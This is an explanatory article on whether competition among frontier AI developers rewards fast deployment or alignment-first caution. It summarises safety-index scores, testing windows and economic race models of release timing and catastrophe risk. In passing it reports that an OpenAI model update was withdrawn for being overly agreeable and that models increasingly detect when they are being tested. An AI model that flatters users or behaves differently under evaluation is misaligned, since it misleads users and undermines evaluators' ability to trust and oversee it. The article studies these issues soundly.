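# Market selection between fast-deployment and alignment-first AI developers

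## The two strategies and what market selection means

Market selection is the process by which competition makes some firms, practices or products spread and others shrink. It bears on every leading AI developer's decision about how long to hold back a system that already works. A small group of companies, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok), compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They also compete for customers, capital and staff, and they disagree, at least in public, about how much evidence of safety a release requires.

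A fast-deployment developer releases a system soon after it works and relies mainly on fixing problems that turn up in use. An alignment-first developer says it will delay, limit or withhold systems until it has enough evidence that they behave as intended. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave that way. These strategies are extremes, and every large company falls somewhere between them.

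Fast deployment can also be defended on safety grounds. Users try a system in more ways than any test team can anticipate, so faults surface sooner. In a post on models that work unattended for long periods, OpenAI argues that developers can use lessons from deployment to strengthen tests and safeguards before widening access. The alignment-first reply is that fixing a model after release can't undo some harms, such as those from a biological weapon it helped someone make.

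### Telling the strategies apart from outside

Company statements are a poor guide to where a firm stands. Better evidence is how long the firm waits between training and releasing a model, what it spends on safety work, which models it withholds or restricts, and whether it keeps its promises when they cost money.

Companies seldom publish the date on which training ended, so the time they give outside testers is the nearest substitute for measuring how quickly they release a model. By this measure, Anthropic, supposedly the more cautious firm, does not stand out from OpenAI. TechBriefly (2025), relaying the accounts of eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but "just days" with later models. Some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities came to light only after two months. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger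 miclchen, collects the testing windows that companies and testers have disclosed. METR, an independent evaluation group, had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5, while Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. Many testing windows remain undisclosed, and miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and checked it only in places. A short outside window also does not rule out months of internal testing.

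Spending on safety is even harder to compare. Outside experts grade nine developers twice a year for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In a survey for the index, the Chinese company Z.ai reported ten or more technical staff on its safety team, while OpenAI and Anthropic each listed several teams but gave no headcount.

A restricted release may reflect a government's request rather than the developer's own strategy. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and the institute counts it among the systems that developers themselves judged too consequential to release without tight restrictions. But *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked it to, and that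 an earlier government directive covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By November 2026, having an unreleased model no longer distinguished one type of developer from the other. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the same worry among staff at both companies.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is the clearest case of a developer losing money to keep a stated limit, but the limit concerned what a customer could do with the model and had little to do with whether the model was ready for release. When it comes to release, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached agreed danger thresholds.

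The table sets the index's scores, on a scale that tops out at 4.3, beside the behaviour that its reviewers and the survey recorded.

| Developer | Score | Nearer alignment-first | Nearer fast deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Gave up a military contract; comparatively detailed safety framework | Retreated from its pause pledge |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Broadest risk testing of the nine | Outside tests finished after broad internal use; leaders can override safety advisers |
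| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Framework covers misalignment and internal use | Retreated from its pause pledge; unclear who can halt a release |
| Meta | 1.32 | Published framework; bounties for catastrophic flaws | Retreated from its pause pledge |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Some safety research built into products | No published framework; no outside testing before release |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Discloses more about misalignment than its Chinese peers | No published framework |
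| xAI | 0.65 | None noted | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | None noted | No published framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | None noted | No full framework; leaders play down frontier risk |

Anthropic can reasonably be placed on the alignment-first side of the middle, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind close behind it, Meta further toward fast deployment, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral near that end. This order is less certain than the AI Safety Index's decimal scores suggest. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a given model performs. Firms score higher for publication and governance, so one that tests carefully but publishes nothing will do badly. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, also campaigns on AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October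 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised.

Critics dispute the label "alignment-first" most sharply in Anthropic's case, because the company builds some of the most capable models, releases them often, and gives outsiders little time to examine them. Anthropic has long answered that a safety-minded firm has to stay at the frontier to influence how others build. But being at the frontier also makes its commercial success hard to interpret, since customers might choose Anthropic for its caution or for the quality of its models.

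### Firms, practices and traits

"The market favours safety" can mean several things, because competition selects firms, practices and model traits. Firms grow or fail. Rivals copy or abandon practices, and a practice can outlive the firm that invented it. Users gradually switch to models whose answers they like, and developers train the next model accordingly.

Suppose an alignment-first company and a fast-deployment company sell rival assistants. Business customers trust the alignment-first company, and it doubles in size. To keep its lead, it cuts its testing from three months to two weeks, the same as its rival. Meanwhile, users of both products give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, and both models become more flattering. The market has then favored the alignment-first company, the fast-deployment practice, and a model trait that neither company intended. This kind of flattery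 has already caused problems in a real product. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding it overly agreeable.

Most worries about competition in AI concern firms' practices. In a race to the bottom, each firm cuts safety because its rivals do or may. A race to the top is competition in which firms copy or exceed each other's safety practices because doing so pays. Both can happen at once, even within a single document. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* described three companies' published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, all of which set conditions for halting development or deployment. More companies have since published such rules, but the leading firms have weakened the expensive part, the commitment to halt regardless of what rivals do.

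### How competition can select without anyone choosing

The idea that markets select firms somewhat as nature selects organisms goes back to the economist Armen Alchian. Economists of his day assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that under uncertainty nobody knows which action will maximise profit, and showed that much of economics holds without the assumption. Firms survive if they realise a profit, whether through wisdom or luck, and disappear if they lose money.

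He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol stations were on another road, different travellers would get through, again without anyone changing course. For AI developers, the petrol represents whatever competition rewards, and a change in law or in buyers' demands could change what is rewarded.

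A profitable practice can also spread through an industry by imitation, even if nobody understands why it works. Firms that cannot work out the best course copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, and sometimes a copying mistake turns out to be an improvement.

Alchian noted limits to the argument that also apply to AI developers. Selection acts only on the strategies firms try, and it rewards the best of those, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. If no developer tries a strict alignment-first strategy, the market cannot show whether one would have prospered. Learning by trial and error also requires that a firm can compare one trial with another, and in a changing environment, Alchian writes, trial and error "becomes survival or death".

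He also warned against reading too much into success. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the early leader is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and an onlooker might credit their leaders with skill. On this view, one can't conclude anything from a long run of success without knowing how many players started and how large their bets were. In frontier AI, a few developers have made enormous bets over only a few years.

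The claim that competition weeds out firms that fail to maximise profit came to be known as the market selection hypothesis. Two Cornell economists later tested its logic. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled an economy in which firms grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Let β stand for an owner's patience (the weight placed on consumption next period relative to this one) and R for the return on the last unit of money invested in the firm. Compare firms k and h by multiplying together, period after period, the ratio

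(β_k × R_k) / (β_h × R_h).

If the running product falls to zero, so does firm k's share of all capital. The firm with better returns therefore wins when owners are equally patient, but a firm with a more patient owner can outlast a more profitable rival. Even when only profit-maximisers survive, the economy need not settle into an efficient state, because growing firms change the prices that made them profitable.

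Outside investors weaken the result. A firm's success then depends partly on how wealthy the investors who favour it become, and Blume and Easley construct cases in which investors with mistaken expectations grow richer and keep funding inferior firms indefinitely.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that the market weeds out mistaken investors under demanding conditions, which Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain in plainer terms. Investors must be equally patient, and markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. Investors then sell their claims on futures they think impossible, and those who judged correctly end up holding the claims on the future that occurs. Without complete markets, the result can fail. Over-optimists may bid up the price of an asset so far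 that better-informed investors choose to save less and gradually disappear from the market.

AI falls well short of these conditions. Nobody can buy a claim that reliably pays out after a worldwide catastrophe, so an investor who estimates that risk correctly cannot profit from being right. An investor who ignores the risk does well in every year without a catastrophe.

### Why safety is hard to price

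The alignment tax is any extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from making a system aligned, compared with an equivalent unaligned one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) call this a safety tax in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* and point out that it can be small or even negative when buyers think only safe products perform well. Their example is the self-driving car, since few people will buy one that crashes, however well it otherwise drives. The same is true of much of what buyers want from AI. If a coding assistant deletes a company's files, the company will notice and complain, and the developer will have a strong reason to fix the fault.

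Safety is harder for buyers to judge when failures are rare or hidden. It is then close to what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after using it. Experts struggle to judge it too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers described having days where they once had weeks, sharing limited access with other testers, and facing models that increasingly detect when they are being tested. They also depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess, which grant access voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute (2026) presents its index as a partial remedy, on the grounds that visible, comparable grades should put reputational pressure on companies that competition might otherwise push towards profit over safety.

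A clean record is weak evidence that a developer is safe. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and another has a 5 percent chance. The safer firm has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the riskier firm about 60 percent. A buyer who initially thought a firm was equally likely to be either kind would, after ten years without a disaster, be only about 60 percent confident that it was the safer one. Frontier models change every few months, so even that evidence would mostly concern products no longer on sale.

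Even buyers who could see the risk perfectly would underpay for safety, because much of the harm would fall on other people. The hazard externality is the part of the danger created by a firm's speed that falls on others, and which the firm therefore leaves out of its decisions. A bank choosing an AI model, for example, has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a pathogen. Strict liability would make developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless, which would shift some of that cost back to them. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing interest in strict liability, but also objections that it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might drive AI companies into their own customers' lines of business.

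### What would count as evidence

If an alignment-first firm also sells the better model, its growth is weak evidence that the market rewards caution. Stronger evidence would be buyers choosing the more cautious developer's product over an equally capable one, or paying more for it, or a developer delaying a release and keeping its customers. Evidence of a fast-deployment advantage would be customers leaving during a delay and not coming back, or capital moving to whichever firm shipped first.

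The best evidence about practices comes from those that burden the firms adopting them. Publishing a safety policy takes little effort, and such policies could spread because of fashion or expected regulation. If rivals copied a long testing period or a binding promise to halt, with no law requiring it, that would be good evidence of a race to the top. If firms abandoned such measures and cited their competitors, that would suggest a race to the bottom. Government restrictions are not evidence of either, because they reflect what officials wanted.

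Testing whether the market selects for a model's traits requires comparisons in which people choose between models without knowing who made them. A preference for honest or reliable answers in these comparisons would be evidence only about safety that users can notice. It would not show whether anyone pays for protection against failures that users cannot notice.

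## What formal models of the race predict

A formal model can show how firms would behave if competition rewarded certain things, such as arriving first, and how large that reward must be before caution is no longer in a firm's interest. It cannot show what buyers of AI want. Most models of AI development predict an equilibrium, a set of choices where no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Every firm may be worse off in an equilibrium than if they had all chosen differently, so they can end up in a race that none of them wants.

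### Two early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI behaves as intended with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. A team earns 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

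The solution is short when teams can see each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as

s ≤ Δ / e.

The most safety a leader can choose is therefore proportional to its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it can choose safety of at most 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.25, the same leader could choose 0.8. Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and extra enmity can both raise the danger. They also found, less obviously, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In their model, however, each team chooses once and cannot react to its rivals.

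*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that firms work out their best strategy. Each firm in the model either follows safety rules or skips them. Skipping them makes a firm s times as fast but carries a probability p that it loses everything it has earned. From time to time, a firm compares its results with another's and tends to adopt the more profitable practice, much as Alchian supposed.

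In a race where the final prize is close and far larger than everyday earnings, two careful firms split the prize, as do two careless ones, but a careless firm competing with a careful one takes all of it. If the industry is divided evenly between the two practices, a careless firm earns 3s(1 − p) times as much as a careful one, where s is its speed relative to a careful firm and p is the risk from skipping safety. Carelessness spreads when this ratio exceeds 1, that is, when p is below 1 − 1/(3s). Yet the firms would all do better being careful whenever p is above 1 − 1/s. For example, if skipping safety makes a firm one and a half times as fast, carelessness spreads at any risk below about 78 percent, although all firms would do better being careful at any risk above about 33 percent.

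This is the closest of these models to market selection, but in a short race a practice's profit comes almost entirely from speed.

### Releasing now or waiting

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study the decision that most directly separates fast-deployment from alignment-first developers: whether to release a working system now or test it first. Their model has two periods and two firms, each with a system that may be unsafe. A firm that releases in the first period learns by the end of that period whether its system is safe, and withdraws it if not. A firm that waits runs private tests, which detect an unsafe system with some probability and never flag a safe one. If only one firm releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of the second-period market. This share is more than half, and the excess is the first-mover advantage.

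An example with invented numbers shows how the pressure to release builds. Suppose that tests are perfect and that the two systems are so alike that either both are safe, with a probability of 80 percent, or both are unsafe. A safe product earns the industry $100 million per period, and an unsafe one costs it $500 million in liability. A firm that releases alone in the first period has an expected loss of $20 million (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20). If both release, they share the sales and the liability, and each has an expected loss of $10 million. In the second period only safe systems remain on sale, so the market is worth an expected $80 million.

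If both firms wait, each gets half of the $80 million, or $40 million. A firm that releases alone gets −20 + 80k, and the rival that waited gets 80 − 80k. If both release, each gets −10 + 40, or $30 million. The table gives a firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, for three values of k.

| First mover's later share | Both wait | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | Both release | Equilibrium |
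|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 32 | 30 | Both wait |
| 70% | 40 | 36 | 24 | 30 | Both wait, or both release |
| 80% | 40 | 44 | 16 | 30 | Both release |

Waiting stops being an equilibrium when −20 + 80k exceeds 40, meaning the first mover can keep more than 75 percent of the later market (k > 0.75). Above that point, each firm releases early whatever the other does, and each ends up with $30 million instead of the $40 million it would have had if both had waited.

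A race can start earlier, at 62.5 percent. Between 62.5 and 75 percent, each firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait and release if it expects its rival to release. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both release, a race driven by the fear of missing out. It can happen because a rival's release threatens the waiting firm's later market share and halves the first-period loss from joining in.

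In their general formula for perfect tests, E is the expected first-period profit from releasing, which is negative, and G is the gain from getting in ahead of the rival:

G = δ(1 − p)(1 − p + ρp)(k − ½).

Here p is the chance that a system is unsafe, δ is the weight firms put on the second period, and ρ measures how closely the two systems' risks are linked. A race is certain when G is larger than the loss |E|, possible when G is between half of |E| and |E|, and ruled out when G is below half of |E|. Because G rises with ρ, a race is more likely between firms with similar systems, such as developers who train similar models by similar methods. If the two systems are likely to be safe together, both firms expect to compete in the later market, where a head start is an advantage.

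When tests are poor, competition can instead make firms too reluctant to release. Release is then the best way to learn whether a system is safe, and if the two systems are alike, a firm can learn by watching its rival's customers. Each firm would like the other to go first, so fewer release than would maximise their joint profits. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the effect of competition depends on the chance that a system is unsafe. At lower risk, the firms release too early; at higher risk, too few of them enter; and at still higher risk, neither would release in the first period even if they coordinated, so competition causes no distortion.

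These regimes compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit, which may itself differ from the public interest. The hazard externality enters as a gap between two numbers, D, the harm to society from an unsafe release, and L, the part of it that the firm pays. A firm ignores D − L. But it also ignores C, the benefit to consumers for each unit of its own profit, which makes it too reluctant to release. The two errors cancel when

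L = D / (1 + C).

Suppose that in the worked game an unsafe release does $2 billion of harm, and a safe one gives consumers $300 million a period on top of the sellers' $100 million. By this formula, the right liability is a quarter of the harm, or $500 million, the figure used above. The firms still race once the first mover can keep 75 percent of the market, because this liability aligns their joint interest with the public's but leaves each firm an incentive to enter before the other.

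Liability above $800 million would end the race in this example at any market share. But the same liability would lead a single firm to hold back some less risky systems whose early release would do more good than harm. Choi and colleagues would prefer to weaken first-mover advantages and make systems less alike. They concede that governments have few ways to do either, and conclude that direct rules on risky releases may be justified.

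The most important assumption here is that a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe system by withdrawing it. If it can't, an early release loses its value as an experiment, and waiting becomes more attractive to a single firm.

### Why more competitors can mean less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

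If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of those resources goes to speed. Suppose, as a simplification, that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms speeds up by 10 percent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to about 10.9 percent, a relative gain of about 9 percent. The larger relative gain gives firms in a crowded industry more reason to put resources into speed.

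The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In smaller markets, they expect to benefit from achieving it. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race. Firms therefore "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

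Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the resources on safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A general restriction on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

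The fragmentation result depends on the pool being fixed. In practice, a new AI company often brings new money and chips, so its entry enlarges the pool as well as dividing it.

### When danger restrains firms

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow more give and take. Their two firms can change speed at any moment and can see each other's progress. Speed runs from 0, a pause, to 1, which they call racing. Meanwhile a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed g, slower than racing. The risk of disaster depends on D, the leading firm's distance above the threshold:

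risk per unit of time = 0 if D ≤ 0, and h₀ + φ(D) if D > 0,

where φ never falls as the distance grows, and rises no faster at large distances than at small ones. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0.

A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both earn more if they advance equally. The alternative to racing is pacing, in which firms at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does.

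Whether pacing can last depends on how the risk compares with the profits that firms give up by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the risk in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would make perpetual racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Its size determines which pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium behaviour |
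|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace together. The upper cutoff is what one firm gives up by slowing down alone. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither will slow down against a rival determined to race.

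In one numerical example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level, each gets about 0.34 per unit of its initial profit when both race forever and 0.40 when both pace. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Greater danger, faster progress on safety, and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

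Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm deploys its internal model only after some delay, and until then the model is invisible to the firm's rival, earns no money and creates no risk. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead throughout the delay before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead afterwards. If the risk is in the middle range and stays below the upper cutoff however far ahead firms run, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short. With the example's other numbers and a constant risk of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Pacing can survive any delay if the risk is above the upper cutoff, but it fails even without secrecy if the risk is below the lower one.

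Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR track it. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could use it only to judge how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to catch cheating.

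*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is much bleaker. It finds that the threat of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter deployment. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe ruins both, whoever causes it. In simplified form, let W be the value of winning, q the chance of catastrophe and D the loss it causes each player. Going first is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and letting the rival go first is worth −qD. The difference is (1 − q)W, which is positive however large D is, so players deploy even when they expect a net loss. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings don't stop the race either, because the winner still takes nearly everything.

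Liability that falls only on the player who deploys does not cancel out, and in Tan's model it closes the region once it reaches twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Sharing enough of the winner's prize with the loser also closes it.

The models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether one firm's restraint can change what its rival does. In Tan's model the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting prevents nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's the rival may slow down in return. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first-mover advantage.

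The bleaker result also depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A LessWrong essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers the case where a losing firm's misaligned AI could also cause one. Joining the race would then add to the danger, and at high levels of risk mutual pausing could become the only equilibrium. This case seems closer to the present industry, in which several companies run frontier models at once and none has won decisively.

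### How much faster firms race than they would together

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the gap between racing and coordination. Gan models three AI companies going through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Going more slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability.

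A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of some value and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating it by about 2.5. Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every company to maximise their joint payoff.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
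|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The figures for racing are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative, and none of its numbers is a forecast. The 69-month rule would also nearly halt capability research. If the companies could agree to only a one-year delay, the chance of catastrophe in the model would still be 47 percent.

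The reasoning behind the table compares the benefit of one more month of delay with its cost. Let V be the amount by which that month lowers the cumulative hazard, the running total of catastrophe risk over the period. Under the common rule, companies keep slowing down until V falls to r, the rate at which they discount later earnings, which is 0.25 percent a month. Racing companies stop slowing much sooner, when

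V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, this comes to about 8.3 percent. A racing company therefore refuses a month's delay unless the delay removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires.

The first term, Nr, contains the hazard externality. Each company keeps the full benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, since the rest falls on its two rivals. This raises the hurdle from 0.25 percent to 0.75 percent. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 percentage points. Neither term includes harm to people outside the industry, so even the common rule protects only the companies' own stakes.

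The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk is harder to determine, because the contest and the externality multiply each other's effect. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making each company count all of the hazard from its own research closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, these figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent, and the externality becomes the larger cause on average. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, can reproduce the assumed race.

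One company's restraint achieves little by comparison. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a little over a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring. Two dangerous projects are still running, and each can still win the prize by finishing before the other.

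Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company committing to caution first. In their model, as UChicago Harris describes it, rivals should slow down when that commitment is credible, and all the companies can end up better off. Gan finds that a little restraint by one company leads the others to slow down if the prize for winning is large relative to the business each company keeps whether or not it wins, but to speed up if the prize is relatively small.

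Gan uses the same formula to judge the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary commitment by six AI and chip companies to safety controls and audits. The accord changes nothing in the formula, so companies gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still make development safer by leading companies to do more safety work. If companies raised safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent, far more than they committed to under the accord, they would also raise research's share from 50 to 75 percent, using all the remaining computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 percent. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

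Adding companies makes the race more dangerous in this model too. When there are two companies, they put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. When there are four or five, they put in the maximum possible, 95 percent, and the chance rises to 81 percent. Unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each newcomer here brings its own computing power, so the result does not depend on dividing a fixed pool. The amount of hazard each newcomer adds does affect the result. If every company carries a fixed hazard of its own, research shares can fall as the industry grows, although the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

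If every company immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance the whole industry. Companies would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual open-weight releases don't meet this condition because they come with a delay, companies keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

### Customers and firms with different values

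None of these models has customers who choose a product because its maker is careful. Choi and colleagues include benefits to consumers, but divide the market according to when firms release. They note that the first mover's extra share can also represent a premium for a safe product, since an early entrant that is still selling in the second period has proved safe in use. Only the firm that took the risk of releasing early earns that premium. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits depend only on capability. Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the companies' payoffs.

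The models also don't include a commercial firm that cares about safety competing against one that doesn't. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model differ in capability, and the firms in Han and colleagues' model differ in their practices, but all of them want the same things. Fudenberg and Koh remark only that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took society's losses into account. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest, with a cautious public entrant that can improve outcomes in some circumstances, but a government-backed project doesn't have to survive on sales. The models therefore describe incentives to race, and can't show whether a market would select alignment-first firms over fast-deployment ones.

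The worked release game gives some idea of what such a model would have to determine. When the first mover keeps 80 percent of the later market, a firm that refuses on principle to release an untested system expects $16 million, while its rival releases alone and expects $44 million. If firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, the careful firm will shrink relative to its rival.

Suppose instead that the careful firm wants to minimize total harm, whoever causes it. In this game, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and a second release only divides the same customers and the same harm between two sellers. Once its rival has released, the careful firm adds no harm by releasing too, and it earns $30 million instead of $16 million. It therefore releases early, so an observer could not tell it from a fast-deployment firm.

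Customers could change the result by changing the first mover's share. If enough of them preferred the tested product to lower that share from 80 to 70 percent, the rival would expect $36 million from releasing alone and $40 million from waiting, so it would wait if the careful firm were certain to wait. The models, however, take the first mover's share as given.

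## Early leads, lock-in and the record of older industries

There is a long-running debate about where a first mover's later market share comes from and whether it lasts. The debate centers on lock-in, a state in which an early lead has become too hard to reverse, whether or not the leading option was the better one. A developer that spends six months testing a finished model may lose its customers for good if AI markets lock in, but otherwise it loses only six months of sales.

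### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how accidents of timing can decide a whole market. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time and make a single, permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience or users benefit from having what others have.

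Suppose customers get 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. If the first three customers are all type R, A has three adopters and B has none. The next type S customer gets 8 + 3 = 11 from A and 10 from B, so chooses A. Every later customer does the same, and A's lead keeps growing. The table shows what happens when the same ten customers, five of each type, arrive in different orders.

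| Order of arrival | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| R R R S S S S S R R | 10 | 0 |
| R R S R R S S S S R | 9 | 1 |
| R S R S R S R S R S | 5 | 5 |
| S S S R R R R R S S | 0 | 10 |

An observer who knew every customer's tastes, but not the order in which they would arrive, could not have predicted which technology would win. The even split in the third row would not last if customers kept arriving in random order, because one technology would eventually get three customers ahead and take the rest of the market.

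In general, A takes over when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s,

where n_A and n_B count earlier adopters, a_S and b_S are what a type S customer gets from A and B before anyone has adopted them, and s is the gain from each earlier adopter. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, adapts Arthur's own figures, in which each adopter adds only 0.1. A lead must then exceed 20. The contest resembles a coin-tossing game that ends when one player is 21 ahead, which takes 441 tosses on average. Each technology wins half the time, but one that is already ten customers ahead wins 74 percent of the time.

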